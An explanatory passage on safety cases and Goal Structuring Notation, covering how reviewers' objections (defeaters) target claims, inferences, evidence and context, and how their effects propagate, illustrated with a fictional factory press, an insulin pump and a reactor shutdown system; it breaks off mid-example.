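# Tracing objections to their targets in structured safety arguments

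## Safety cases and the elements of a structured argument

A safety case is a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Safety cases and security cases are both kinds of assurance case, the general name for an argument of this form that a system will behave as intended in a defined setting. The definitions of safety case and assurance case follow the Safety-Critical Systems Club's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021). When an author divides the argument into labelled parts, a reviewer can point to the part an objection applies to, and the author can work out what else the objection weakens. How easily they can do this depends on what the parts are and how they connect.

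The organisation that creates the risk usually writes the safety case. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, traces this practice to the Robens Report of 1972, in which a British government committee on health and safety law argued that whoever creates a risk is responsible for controlling it. The committee also wanted regulations to set goals and leave the methods to industry. Once the case is written, a regulator, a certification authority or an independent assessor examines it. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a policy report that applies the method to AI, similarly describes most cases as part of a regulatory process with independent challenge and review.

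A safety case supports the decision on whether a system may go into service. According to Habli, Alexander and Hawkins in *Safety Cases*, new systems in British defence, nuclear power and rail need a safety case before the authorities will certify and approve them. The US Food and Drug Administration asks for one from companies that want to sell infusion pumps. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell*, suggest recording the decision in a "sentencing statement", which explains why the case justifies deployment.

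According to Rushby, a safety case usually describes the system and its environment, explains how the operator manages safety, and gives evidence that the operator has found the risks and controlled them. It also names the laws and standards that apply, and includes an independent judgement that the evidence is enough. The argument is the part of the case that explains why this material, taken together, supports the conclusion that the system is safe.

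Safety cases are widely used, but how much good they do is uncertain. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, the public inquiry recommended safety cases for the British offshore industry. Within a decade of the reform, reportable accidents there had fallen by more than 75%, but there was no comparison group, so nobody can tell how much of the fall the safety cases caused. Habli and colleagues, who work on safety cases at the University of York, call the evidence for the value of safety cases poor. They add that most other safety activities have the same problem because their effects are so hard to measure.

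### From prose to structured arguments

The British nuclear industry began using safety cases for plant design in the 1950s. The core of each early case was a narrative that described the design and the reasons for it. In the late 1970s Britain considered adopting an American reactor type that relied more heavily on computers, including for emergency shutdown, and the engineers working on the safety case found no good way to fit computer systems into it. According to Rushby, they solved this by requiring an explicit argument that explained how the evidence met the safety goals.

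An explicit argument could still be very hard to find. Authors kept writing in continuous prose, and in 1995 Wilson, Kelly and McDermid of the University of York reported that they had always had to annotate and cross-reference industrial safety cases to find the argument. The argument was often convincing, but "the onus on discovering the argument was on the reader". SCSC calls this work "industrial archaeology" and notes that it can lead to rounds of review comments about presentation while the reasoning goes largely unexamined. *Tool Support for Assurance Case Development* (2022) gives two reasons for using structured arguments that address these problems: they make explicit which evidence supports which claim, and they make the case easier to understand and criticise.

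### The Goal Structuring Notation

The York group responded with the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which diagrams an argument's claims, reasoning, evidence and context as separate, labelled elements. It began in the early 1990s in the ASAM-II research project, and drew on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of everyday argument and on goal-based methods for writing software requirements. Tim Kelly developed it further in his doctoral thesis at York. Users in industry and universities then wrote a shared standard, which first appeared in November 2011.

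Version 3, published in May 2021, is still the current edition. It extended the notation for modules, which are self-contained parts of an argument, and added a way to draw challenges in the diagram. A working group of practitioners, academics and tool vendors maintains it. Two other standards cover related topics but do not replace it. The *Structured Assurance Case Metamodel*, published by the Object Management Group, a computing standards consortium, defines a data model for assurance cases that can express every GSN concept. It recommends storing cases in that model but allows them to be drawn in GSN. ISO/IEC's international standard *Systems and software engineering* requires an assurance case to contain at least a top-level claim, systematic argumentation, evidence and explicit assumptions. It does not set quality requirements for these, so a poor case can still comply.

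GSN has six core elements. The table gives each with its usual label and its nearest equivalent in Claims-Arguments-Evidence (CAE), the other widely used notation.

| GSN element | Label | Content | Nearest CAE term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | G | A claim: one statement that is either true or false | Claim |
| Strategy | S | An explanation of how a goal follows from the goals below it | Argument |
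| Solution | Sn | A reference to an item of evidence | Evidence |
| Context | C | Information that a reader needs to interpret a goal or strategy, or a reference to it | Explanatory text inside a claim |
| Assumption | A | A statement that the author relies on without supporting it | Assumption or side-claim |
| Justification | J | The author's reason for stating a goal or choosing a strategy | Justification, within the argument |

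Two kinds of link join these elements. SupportedBy runs down from a goal to what supports it, which can be other goals, a solution, or a strategy that leads to other goals. If G1 has SupportedBy links to G2 and G3, the author is asserting that G2 and G3, if both true, are enough to establish G1. InContextOf runs sideways from a goal or strategy to a context, an assumption or a justification. The standard forbids loops, so a goal can never support itself, even indirectly. It allows one goal to support several others, so the structure need not be a tree.

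Strategies explain the steps of an argument, a smaller role than their place in the diagram suggests. SCSC compares them to the remark "divide both sides by y" between two lines of algebra. The remark helps a reader check the step, but the derivation holds without it. An author should likewise be able to delete every strategy and leave the chain of claims intact. For this reason, GSN lets authors omit a strategy when the step seems obvious. Rushby dislikes this freedom because readers may then each supply a different strategy.

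A context or an assumption applies to the element it is linked to, and the whole argument beneath that element inherits it. The author need not repeat it lower down, and nothing lower down may contradict it. A justification applies only to the element it is linked to. Inheritance makes one error easy to miss. Suppose a high-level goal makes a claim about a system's "software", but further down the author uses the word to mean only application software. The lower goals may all be true, but they leave out the operating system, so the higher goal loses part of its support without any visible break in the diagram.

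Engineers have also disagreed about what a context element means. Rushby describes three readings that Patrick Graydon of NASA distinguished. A context that refers to a system's definition could assert that the system in operation matches that definition, only supply background information, or fix what the words in the goal mean. Graydon and Rushby both prefer the third reading. The difference matters to a reviewer because a definition, unlike a statement of fact, cannot be false. In Version 3, context defines or limits the scope of a claim, but a contextual statement also makes an assertion, so the question is not quite settled.

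CAE came from Adelard, a London safety consultancy, and expresses much the same content as GSN. Newcomers are most likely to be confused by the word "argument", which in CAE means the explanation of a single step and elsewhere usually means the whole structure. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) calls the explanation of a single step an "argument step" to avoid this confusion. CAE arrows also point the opposite way from GSN's, from the support up to the claim. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* makes the argument element optional, much as GSN does with strategies. The two notations correspond least closely on assumptions, because a CAE side-claim states a condition that a step needs in order to hold, and the author may support that condition with evidence.

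### An industrial press as an example

The standard illustrates GSN with a fictional automated press in a factory, the "CCC Whatford Plant". In the outline of the argument below, each element is indented under the one it helps to support or explain.

- G1: The press is acceptably safe to operate within CCC Whatford Plant. *Context: C1, the press design; C2, the press operation; C3, the plant.*
  - S1: Argument by addressing all identified operating hazards. *Context: C4, the list of identified operating hazards.*
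    - G2: There is sufficient mitigation of the hazard "operator hands trapped by press plunger".
    - G3: There is sufficient mitigation of the hazard "operator hands trapped by press drive machinery".
      - G8: A safety cage surrounds the motor, clutch and drive belts.
        - G10: The design of the press provides adequate protection features.
          - Sn11: Inspection report.
      - G9: The press will halt safely if anyone tampers with the safety cage.
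    - G4: There is sufficient mitigation of the hazard "operator upper body trapped by press drive machinery".
  - S2: Argument of compliance with all applicable safety standards and regulations. *Context: C5, the list of those standards and regulations.*
    - G5: The press complies with the UK regulations on the provision and use of work equipment.
    - G6: The press complies with the UK enactment of the Machinery Directive, a European law.
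    - G7: The programmable electronic part of the press complies with IEC 61508, an international standard for the safety of such systems.

The top goal, G1, leaves "acceptably safe" undefined. SCSC defends this on the grounds that the argument below G1 gives the phrase its meaning. Here it means that the press has adequate protection against each hazard on one list and meets each standard on another. The author needs both lines of argument, so without S1 and the goals beneath it, compliance with the three standards would not be enough to support G1 as the author has argued it.

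The branch under G3 is the most developed. Its claim is that operators will not catch their hands in the drive machinery, because a cage surrounds the moving parts (G8) and the press stops if someone interferes with the cage (G9). G8 rests on G10, a claim about the design, and G10 rests on the inspection report Sn11. G9 has nothing below it except a note that more explanation is required. The other hazard goals and the three compliance goals have no evidence either, so the argument in this deliberately unfinished teaching example does not yet establish G1.

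The intermediate goals are still useful. If G1 were linked straight to G8, a reader would face the claim that a whole press is safe because some drive belts have a cage around them. S1 and G3 fill in the missing steps: safety means dealing with the hazards, trapped hands are one of the hazards, and the cage deals with that one. The example is weaker at the bottom. SCSC advises that the goal directly above a solution should state unambiguously what property of the evidence the argument relies on. "Adequate protection features" follows that advice only loosely, because an inspector might well confirm that the cage is there without judging whether it is adequate.

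Each context's scope depends on its position in the argument. C1, C2 and C3 are attached to the top goal, so they apply to the whole argument. An inspection of an identical press in another factory would therefore need further argument before it counted as evidence here. C4 applies to the hazard goals and the branch under G3, and C5 applies only to G5, G6 and G7.

### Why the argument falls short of proof

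Arguments like this one are inductive, meaning that their premises give strong grounds for the conclusion but do not guarantee it. Rushby explains that safety engineers accept inductive arguments because nobody can test every path through software of even moderate size or know everything about a system and its surroundings. A SupportedBy link therefore records the author's assertion that the support is sufficient, and the reader has to decide whether to believe it.

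In the press example, G1 could be false even if G2, G3 and G4 are all true, because C4 lists only the hazards that somebody has identified. The press might have another that nobody thought of, such as fragments flying from a cracked die. An author could attach an assumption to S1 that the list is complete, as SCSC does in a different example. This would make the doubt visible to a reviewer, though it would not make the press any safer.

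There is no generally accepted way to measure how strong an inductive argument is, so evaluating one depends heavily on judgement. Bloomfield and Rushby want to reduce this reliance by making each reasoning step deductive wherever possible, so that the lower claims, if true, entail the higher one. For a step that works through a list, this requires evidence that the list is complete and that what holds for each item holds for the whole. In the press argument, the author would have to show that C4 omits no hazard and that protecting against each hazard separately makes the press safe, with no dangerous interaction between the protections. This takes a lot of extra work and may be impossible for some systems, in which case Bloomfield and Rushby want the author to acknowledge the gap openly and give it special attention. Even a fully deductive argument would still rest on uncertain evidence.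 For example, the inspector who wrote Sn11 may have missed a loose bolt.

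## What an objection can be aimed at

A reader may doubt the press argument because the hazard list C4 omits a hazard, or because the inspector overlooked a loose bolt and the inspection report Sn11 is therefore inaccurate. Either part may be sound even if the other is not. The author needs to know which one a reviewer doubts, because adding hazards to C4 will not correct a faulty inspection.

Reviewers often start with a vague concern. *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) calls any concern about a case a doubt. Investigation should sharpen the doubt into a defeater, a specific challenge that, if it stands, defeats one claim, inference or item of evidence in the argument. SCSC notes that people sometimes use the word for challenges that end without defeating anything. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies the method to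 the most capable AI models, treats a safety case as incomplete until its developers have refuted each defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt.

A defeater with no clear target is hard for a safety argument's author to address. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) found several published defeaters that amounted to "Unless it doesn't work". They propose a standard form on which the reviewer names the affected claim or item of evidence and explains how the failure would happen.

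### The possible targets

GSN Version 3 lets a reviewer challenge any element of an argument and any link between elements. In practice there are five kinds of target: a claim, an inference from some claims to another, an item of evidence, a contextual element, and the link that attaches evidence or context to a claim. The table gives invented objections to the press argument, including two aimed at links.

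| Target | Part of the press argument | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | G8: a safety cage surrounds the motor, clutch and drive belts | The cage leaves one belt exposed |
| Inference | G8 and G9 together establish G3, that operators' hands are safe from the drive machinery | Neither goal rules out a mesh wide enough for a hand |
| Evidence | Sn11, the inspection report | The inspector signed the report without visiting the plant |
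| Contextual element | C4, the list of identified hazards | Somebody lost a page when copying the list |
| Link from evidence to claim | Sn11 supports G10, that the protection features are adequate | The inspector checked that the cage was there but did not judge whether it was adequate |
| Link from context to claim | C1, the press design, applies to G1 | The design document is accurate, but the plant bought a different model |

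Evidence and its link to a claim need separate entries because either can be sound while the other is faulty. The same goes for context, since a document can be accurate but describe the wrong press.

The cause of a problem is a poor guide to which part of a safety argument it affects. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) sorts defeaters from six safety arguments into seven categories, such as logical fallacies, changes in the operating context and weaknesses in the evidence. One example is the claim that a small drone's battery will be adequate for its mission. Two of its defeaters are in the contextual category: strong wind drains the battery, and a misconfigured battery monitor gives false readings. The wind could make the claim false, whereas the monitor doesn't change the battery's charge but means that its readings are no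 longer good evidence. A checklist of causes can help a reviewer find both problems, but the reviewer still has to work out what each one affects.

### Rebutting, undercutting and undermining

Philosophers also classify objections by how they damage an argument. A rebutting objection is a reason to think that a claim is false. An undercutting objection is a reason to think that the premises, even if true, do not support the claim. An undermining objection is a reason to doubt the evidence or another premise.

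Bloomfield and Rushby trace the idea of a defeater to the philosopher John Pollock, who distinguished rebutting from undercutting in work published in 1987. Weinstock, Goodenough and Klein later added undermining as part of eliminative argumentation, a method that builds confidence in a claim by ruling out reasons it might be false. The neighbouring field of argumentation theory studies which of several competing arguments survive each other's attacks. Its abstract form, which began with Phan Minh Dung, treats each argument as a single point in a graph and records only which arguments attack which. This is too coarse for someone writing a safety case, who also needs to know which part of an argument is attacked.

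SCSC illustrates undercutting with an argument whose premise is that a car is travelling at 80 mph and whose conclusion is that the driver is breaking the speed limit. A reviewer points out that the car is on a private road. The car is still doing 80, but its speed no longer shows that the driver is breaking the limit. The conclusion could still be true, because the road's owner might have set a limit of 20 mph. If the road had no limit, the conclusion would be false, and the same objection would rebut as well as undercut. The reviewer could undermine the argument by showing that the speed gun was faulty.

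SCSC illustrates rebutting with the claim "Failure Mode X has never occurred". A report of an incident where it did occur directly contradicts the claim, whatever evidence the author offered for it.

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) connects undercutting to Toulmin's account of argument. In that account, a warrant is the reason that links data to a claim, and an undercutting objection can be seen as a challenge to the warrant. Toulmin's terms can be confusing because he used "rebuttal" for the exceptional circumstances, such as the private road, in which a claim might not hold.

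A successful rebuttal of a safety claim suggests that something may be wrong with the system, and the engineers may have to change it. If an objection undercuts or undermines the argument, the system may still be safe, and the author may need only a better argument or better evidence. Safety arguments are generally inductive, so a reviewer can in theory always undercut one by finding some circumstance in which the premises are true and the conclusion false. SCSC therefore advises reviewers to use judgement and not to hold authors to a standard of proof they cannot reach.

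### Two definitions in one standard

GSN Version 3 contains two sets of definitions for rebutting and undercutting. SCSC's guidance on reviewing arguments, which contains the speeding car example, distinguishes them by target, as above. Its guidance on drawing challenges in a diagram distinguishes them by the form of the challenge. There, a challenge rebuts if the reviewer makes it with a goal, supported by a counter-argument, and undercuts if the reviewer makes it with a solution that refers to counter-evidence. Either kind can challenge any part of the argument.

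The two sets can classify the same objection in opposite ways. If a reviewer attaches the incident report directly to the claim about Failure Mode X, the report rebuts the claim when judged by its target but undercuts it when judged by its form. The reverse happens when a reviewer argues at length that two goals are too weak to support the goal above them. This is undercutting when judged by target, but in SCSC's worked example such an argument "rebuts" the inference.

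In footnotes in both places, SCSC acknowledges the conflict and promises to resolve it in the next version, which it has not yet published. Hawkins follows the definitions by target. In one of Hawkins's diagrams, the rebuttal is counter-evidence (a threat missing from a threat register), and the undercutting challenge is a counterclaim (that structured brainstorming is a poor method). The definitions by target are more useful for tracing an objection because they identify which part of the argument it damages. From here on, "rebutting" and "undercutting" have those meanings, whatever form the objection takes.

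### Sound evidence put to a bad use

SCSC warns that it is "all too easy" to challenge an item of evidence that is valid in its own right when the fault is in how the author used it. Suppose a reviewer of the press argument rejects Sn11 because the inspector never judged whether the cage was adequate. The author can reply, correctly, that the inspection was careful and the report is accurate. They could continue this exchange without discussing whether the cage was adequate.

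Choosing the wrong target also distorts the rest of the argument. If the author had also used Sn11 to support a second goal, that the cage is in place, rejecting the report would remove sound support for that goal. SCSC says that such a defeat will have an unclear effect on the rest of the structure and may make the structure itself invalid. The reviewer should have challenged the link between Sn11 and G10.

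Bloomfield and Rushby make this mistake less likely by bringing evidence into an argument in two steps. The lower claim is about "something measured", for example that engineers tested the software against its requirements and the tests reached a certain level of code coverage. The claim above it is about "something useful", for example that the program contains no unreachable code. A reviewer who accepts the measurement but questions what it shows can then direct the objection at the step between the two claims.

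### Inferences from several goals

When two or more goals support another, a reviewer can challenge their links only as a group. In the press argument, the author asserts that G8 and G9 together are enough for G3. The author does not assert that G8 alone is enough, so an objection that it isn't would not contradict anything the author asserted. SCSC therefore treats the links as a single inference.

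In GSN, a single challenge cannot target several links. To challenge both links between G3 and its two supporting goals at once, someone first has to insert a strategy between them, such as "Argument by enclosing the machinery and protecting the enclosure". The reviewer can then challenge that strategy. If a goal has only one supporting goal, the reviewer can challenge the link directly.

This solution is slightly odd, because strategies carry no part of the argument. The inserted one only gives the reviewer something to point to.

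It also leaves some objections without a convenient target. G1 has two strategies below it, one about hazards and one about compliance with standards. A reviewer might accept both but think that together they do not fully support G1, for example because neither covers operator training. This objection is to the two strategies in combination. GSN does not allow one strategy to support another, so the author cannot add a strategy above the two and would have to merge them before the reviewer could challenge the whole step.

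In Bloomfield and Rushby's method, claims cannot link directly to other claims. An argument node always stands between them, so every inference has a target from the start. Most steps also have a side-claim that states a condition the step needs. Write P for the parent claim, A and B for the claims below it and W for the side-claim, with ∧ for "and" and ⊃ for "implies". The author asserts:

W ⊃ ((A ∧ B) ⊃ P)

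This is logically equivalent to:

(W ∧ A ∧ B) ⊃ P

The side-claim therefore has the same logical role as any other supporting claim, and a reviewer can rebut it in the same way. In the press argument, W would be the claim that C4 is complete and that the argument also covers combinations of hazards. The objection "you have missed one" would then contradict W instead of attacking the inference. This works only for the conditions that the author wrote down. If W includes the claim that the list is complete but omits combinations of hazards, a reviewer worried about combinations still has to challenge the argument node.

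### Safety arguments and confidence arguments

Some objections concern how far to trust a part of the argument. Authors have often tried to answer these inside the argument itself, so a claim about a hazard may sit beside claims about the testers' competence or the reliability of their tools. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) proposed separating the two kinds of claims. The safety argument covers only how the system's risks are controlled, and every claim in it must be about the system or its parts. A separate confidence argument explains why a reader should trust the safety argument.

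The two arguments meet at assurance claim points, shown in the diagram as small black squares. Each square marks one assertion in the safety argument and refers the reader to the reasons for trusting it. The assertion may be that some goals are enough to establish another, that a contextual element is right for the goal or strategy it applies to, or that an item of evidence is enough for its claim. Undercutting and undermining objections are likely to target these assertions, so the squares also show a reviewer where to look for the author's answer.

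In a confidence argument, the author has to give grounds for believing the assertion, identify what they do not know, and explain why the remaining gaps are acceptable. Hawkins and colleagues call these gaps assurance deficits. An author can justify accepting one by showing that contrary evidence is unlikely to exist, or that the rest of the safety argument depends very little on the point in question.

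Their example is a hypothetical insulin pump. The top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use, and one of its contextual elements is the pump's design documentation. A reviewer could doubt this documentation in two ways:

- **Trustworthiness** is freedom from flaws. The word processor might have corrupted the document, for instance. The author replies that nobody has reported such a fault in the software, and that tests of the finished pump would probably expose any error in the document.
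- **Appropriateness** is whether the document is the right one for the claim. A patient might have altered the pump, so that a flawless document no longer describes the device in use. The author replies that there are no reports of patients tampering with pumps, and that the pump's own checks would very probably detect it.

Checking the document for errors would not address the altered pump. Hawkins and colleagues put a single assurance claim point on the link and use it to address both trustworthiness and appropriateness. When SCSC adopted the example for GSN Version 3, it split the point in two. It put the trustworthiness point on the contextual element, because trustworthiness concerns the document itself, and kept the appropriateness point on the link, because appropriateness concerns the document's relation to the claim.

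A reviewer can also object that a definition is inappropriate, even though a definition cannot be false. The pump argument defines a "commanded" infusion as one that occurs at the time and in the amount the patient requested. Some modern pumps communicate by Bluetooth, and Hawkins and colleagues point out that the definition may be unsuitable if it leaves unclear whether an infusion caused by a hacker counts as commanded. Hawkins raises a similar problem in the 2025 version of the example, where "routine use" means use according to the user's guide. Hospital staff may use the pump in ways the guide does not describe, so the claim about routine use could be true without covering what happens on the ward.

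Separate arguments have a drawback. Hawkins and colleagues concede that people writing large safety arguments may be unable to justify every assertion and may have to concentrate on those that matter most for reducing risk. The evidence of benefit is also limited, because they report clearer and smaller safety arguments from preliminary experience but give no measurements.

### Hard cases

Suppose an author supports a claim about version 3 of a program with test results from version 2. SCSC treats this as a problem of relevance between evidence and conclusion. Hawkins and colleagues list accidentally testing the wrong version as a flaw in testing, alongside corrupted results. Whether the objection undercuts or undermines depends on which version the test report records. If the report correctly identifies version 2, the objection undercuts the link between the report and the claim. The author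 could answer it by showing that no later change affects the behaviour tested. If the testers thought they were running version 3 and recorded that, the report is false and the objection undermines it. Correcting the report would not be enough, because the author would still need to show that results from version 2 are relevant to version 3.

An assumption is harder to spot when it is labelled as context. In one of SCSC's examples, the goal is the claim that a system's failure rate is below one in a million per year, and the attached context is "System has no common mode failures", meaning that no single cause can disable several parts at once. This statement could be false, but a reader who takes context to mean background information may never question it. SCSC would relabel it as an assumption. If a reviewer then objected that two backup units shared a power supply, the objection would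 undermine that assumption. It would not settle whether the failure rate was too high, since the shared supply might be extremely reliable.

Evidence can be misplaced in the same way. SCSC shows an author attaching a fault tree to the same goal, as context. A fault tree analyses how component failures could combine to make the system fail. The author is relying on it to show that the failure rate is low, so it should be a solution. A reviewer who thinks it doesn't show this needs a SupportedBy link to challenge, but the diagram has only an InContextOf link.

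Strategies can also contain claims. SCSC's example of a badly worded strategy is "Interlocks used", where an interlock is a device that prevents a machine from running in an unsafe state. This is a claim about the machine that might be false. SCSC would rewrite the strategy as "Argument by appeal to the use of interlocks" and put any claim about the machine in a goal, where evidence can support it. Otherwise a reviewer who finds an interlock missing can only challenge the strategy, which in GSN means that the inference has failed. But the reviewer may accept the inference, since interlocks might well make the machine safe if they were fitted. An author can check for this mistake by deleting the strategy and seeing whether the argument loses a claim about the system.

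One recorded defeater may combine several objections. Gohar and colleagues give the example of a drone that combines data from several sensors to detect nearby hazards. On their form, the affected claim is that the drone reliably identifies all such hazards, but the type of defeater is "Evidence Validity". The stated rationale concerns a third target, the assumption that several sensors make detection more reliable, when badly calibrated sensors can amplify each other's errors. The missed detections described on the form would rebut the claim, while the point about calibration undercuts the inference from several sensors to reliable detection. A reviewer would do better to record these two objections separately, because the argument's author could answer one without answering the other.

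A hazard missing from the list is the hardest of these cases to classify. In Hawkins's version of the pump argument, the hazard log contains only low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection, and each has its own goal. Experience with earlier pumps then reveals another hazard, allergic reactions to the pump's materials. This objection undercuts the inference, because controlling the three logged hazards is no longer enough to show that the pump is safe. It does not by itself rebut the top claim, since the reactions might be so rare or mild that the pump is still adequately safe. The three hazard goals may all be true, and the contextual element is still correct because it defines the identified hazards as those in the log.

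An objection about the same missing hazard has a different target if the author has asserted that the list of hazards is complete. Another example from Hawkins and colleagues includes the assumption that "All hazards are completely and correctly identified", and an objection about allergic reactions would undermine an assumption like that. In Bloomfield and Rushby's method, completeness would be a side-claim, and the objection would rebut it.

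Hawkins first responds by adding allergic reactions to the hazard log. This corrects the list, but the argument then needs a fourth goal to show the new risk is under control. The 2011 version already had such a goal. The author also has to consider why the original hazard analysis missed the problem, since the same weakness could have hidden other hazards. Hawkins addresses this in a confidence argument about how the engineers compiled the log, and adds a process for users to report new hazards once the pump is in service.

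## Recording an objection and following its effects

Once a reviewer has objected to the press argument, someone has to record the finding: which part of the argument it targets, what the author did about it and how the matter ended. Otherwise a person who reopens the case years later cannot tell whether the doubt still matters. A short record of the objection about the inspection might look like this:

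| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Finding | The inspector never judged whether the cage was adequate |
| Target | The link from the inspection report Sn11 to G10, that the protection features are adequate |
| Goals to check | G10, G8, G3, G1 |
| Response | The company commissioned a second inspection, and Sn11 now refers to the new report |
| Outcome | Closed: the reviewer accepts the new report |

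The author could also have closed the finding by showing that the reviewer had misread the report. If a second inspection were impossible, the author might accept the doubt and record why the press can run despite it.

The record depends on stable labels. SCSC requires each element's identifier to be unique within its module, so "Sn11" refers to only one element in the press argument. GSN does not give links identifiers, so the reviewer has to identify a link by naming the elements at both ends.

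### Drawing challenges in GSN

GSN Version 3 has a notation for drawing objections, called the dialectic extension, which adds one kind of link and one mark. A Challenges link is a dashed arrow from the reviewer's counterclaim (a goal) or counter-evidence (a solution) to the part it challenges, which can be another Challenges link. A cross drawn over an element or link marks it as defeated.

SCSC treats a challenge made with a goal as complete only when the reviewer has supported it with argument and evidence, but it is less strict about when the cross goes on. In its worked example, a challenge defeats its target as soon as somebody draws it, and the cross comes off if the author answers successfully. SCSC also allows teams to investigate the doubt before adding the cross. Readers need to know which process the team used, because under the first one a cross may mean only that nobody has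 replied yet.

The worked example uses an argument whose elements have labels but no content. Reviewers make four challenges, and the author answers three of them. In the labels, C stands for a challenge and CC for an answer to one.

| Challenge | Target | Author's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG1, a claim with its own argument | G2 | CCSn1 defeats the link from CG1 to G2 | G2 is valid again |
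| CSn2, counter-evidence | G5 | CCG1 defeats CSn2 | G5 is valid again |
| CG3, a claim with its own argument | Sn3 | CCSn3 defeats CG3 | Sn3 is valid again |
| CG4, a claim with its own argument | S2, the strategy that joins G7 and G8 to G4 | None | S2 remains defeated |

Unlike CSn2 and CG3, CG1 stays in place without a cross, and the author shows only that it has no bearing on G2. In the press argument, G8 is the claim that a cage surrounds the motor, clutch and drive belts. Suppose a reviewer challenges G8 with a photograph of an exposed belt. If the photograph shows a different press, the author can defeat the photograph. If it shows the right press but the belt only turns a dust fan, the photograph is accurate, and the author should defeat its link to G8. In both cases G8 loses its cross but is no better supported than before the challenge.

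CG4 is the challenge that succeeds. SCSC concludes that G7 and G8 are not enough to support G4, but it still considers G4 true and does not mark it with a cross. G4 is now unsupported, and the author has to resolve this before the argument is finished. A reader who looked only for crosses would miss the problem.

### Why SCSC leaves propagation to experts

Propagation means working out which other parts of an argument a successful objection weakens. SCSC says this depends on the case and needs expert judgement. It suggests that the author record the reasons in the text accompanying the diagram.

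The diagram does not show how seriously the loss of one supporting goal affects the goal above it. In a smaller example, G1 rests on G2, G3 and G4, and counter-evidence defeats G4. SCSC suggests that the three supporting goals might concern the product, the process that produced it and its record in the field (SCSC's explanation labels them G1, G2 and G3, apparently by mistake). Losing the field record weakens G1 and everything that relies on G1, but SCSC judges that G1 is still valid. Losing one goal would be far more serious if each dealt with a different deadly hazard, yet the diagram would look the same. The links represent only the claim that the three goals together are enough for G1, so a reader cannot tell from them whether two would be enough.

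The effects of a defeat also propagate through challenges. If the author defeats one item of evidence in a reviewer's counter-argument, somebody has to judge whether the rest of the counter-argument still defeats its target. SCSC expects that people will more often rebuild an argument than trace crosses through it, especially when the challenge is strong.

### The greatest possible reach of an objection

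Anyone with the diagram can work out which goals an objection could weaken, but only an expert can decide whether it actually weakens them. Kelly and McDermid, in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*, give rules for following a challenge along the links. A challenge to an item of evidence may affect every goal that relies on it. A challenge to a contextual element may affect everything that inherits it, and whatever those elements support.

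For counting goals, this comes down to a simple calculation. Let A(x) be the set of goals from which SupportedBy links lead down to x, directly or through other elements, and include x if it is itself a goal. An objection to the goal or solution x can reach at most:

R(x) = A(x)

An objection to an inference, or to the link between evidence and a goal, can reach the supported goal and the goals above it. For a context or assumption c that applies to an element e, let D(e) be e together with everything beneath it. The reach is then the union of A(d) for every element d in D(e):

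R(c) = ⋃ A(d), for all d in D(e)

In the press argument, the inspection report Sn11 supports G10, which supports G8, which supports G3, which supports G1 through the strategy S1. A defect in the report can therefore affect 4 of the 10 goals. A defect in the hazard list C4 can affect 7, because C4 applies to S1, which has G2, G3, G4, G8, G9 and G10 beneath it and G1 above it.

| Target of the objection | Goals within reach | Count |
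|---|---|---|
| The inference from the hazard and compliance arguments to G1 | G1 | 1 |
| G7, compliance with IEC 61508 | G7, G1 | 2 |
| G9, the press halts if anyone tampers with the cage | G9, G3, G1 | 3 |
| Sn11, the inspection report | G10, G8, G3, G1 | 4 |
| C5, the list of standards | G5, G6, G7, G1 | 4 |
| C4, the list of identified hazards | G2, G3, G4, G8, G9, G10, G1 | 7 |
| C1, the press design | All | 10 |

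This calculation applies to doubts about an argument as it stands. If the author responds by rewording a goal, Kelly and McDermid also check the elements below that goal, because the author chose them to support the old wording.

### Why reach is not a verdict

A high reach only means that there are many goals to check. The reach is 7 in each of the following cases, though the effects differ. If C4 omits a hazard, only G1 loses support. If C4 describes one hazard wrongly, for instance by ignoring the danger the drive machinery poses to maintenance workers, G3 may address the wrong danger, but G2 and G4 are unaffected. A spelling mistake in C4 weakens no goals.

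Kelly and McDermid call their rules pessimistic because the rules flag every goal an objection might affect. An engineer then checks each goal and dismisses those where the effect is harmless. Kelly and McDermid recommend recording the reasons for each "no-impact" decision, because an engineer who wrongly dismisses one goal may never look at the goals above it.

The count also depends on how finely the author divided the argument. Inserting two intermediate goals between G8 and G10 would raise the reach of Sn11 from 4 of 10 goals to 6 of 12, even though the press had not changed. Every objection in the table can reach the top goal, G1, because the author included each element to support it, so reaching G1 does not indicate that an objection is serious.

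The reach is also not a true upper bound if the diagram leaves out a dependency. Kelly and McDermid give the example of engineers using an analysis of how components fail to build a fault tree. An error in the analysis affects the fault tree, but an argument that cites both documents may not link them. The press argument could have the same problem. IEC 61508 requires a hazard analysis, so if C4 came from that analysis, a serious flaw in it could also cast doubt on G7, which the calculation leaves out.

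### Kelly and McDermid's process for damage and repair

Kelly and McDermid designed their process for safety cases already in use, which new data, a design change or a new regulation may challenge. It has a damage phase, in which engineers find out what the challenge affects, and a recovery phase, in which they repair the argument. The five steps are:

1. Recognise that something challenges the safety case.
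2. Express it as a challenge to particular elements of the argument.
3. Follow the links to find what it may damage.
4. Decide how to recover.
5. Repair the argument, starting from the highest damaged claim and working down to the evidence.

A challenge can be very hard to recognise because it may arise without anyone raising an objection. British trains had a buzzer that warned drivers of danger, and a safety case might assume that drivers respond to it. If the buzzer sounds too often, drivers may learn to cancel it by reflex. The assumption then fails even though the equipment has not changed.

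The later steps are easier to see in the example of a computer that shuts down a nuclear reactor. Goal G.TIM is the claim that the system responds in under 5 seconds. Two pieces of evidence support it. An analysis of the program code gave a worst case of 2.7 seconds, and the slowest response in testing took 2.4 seconds. After the safety case has been accepted, someone finds a flaw in the tool that analysed the code.

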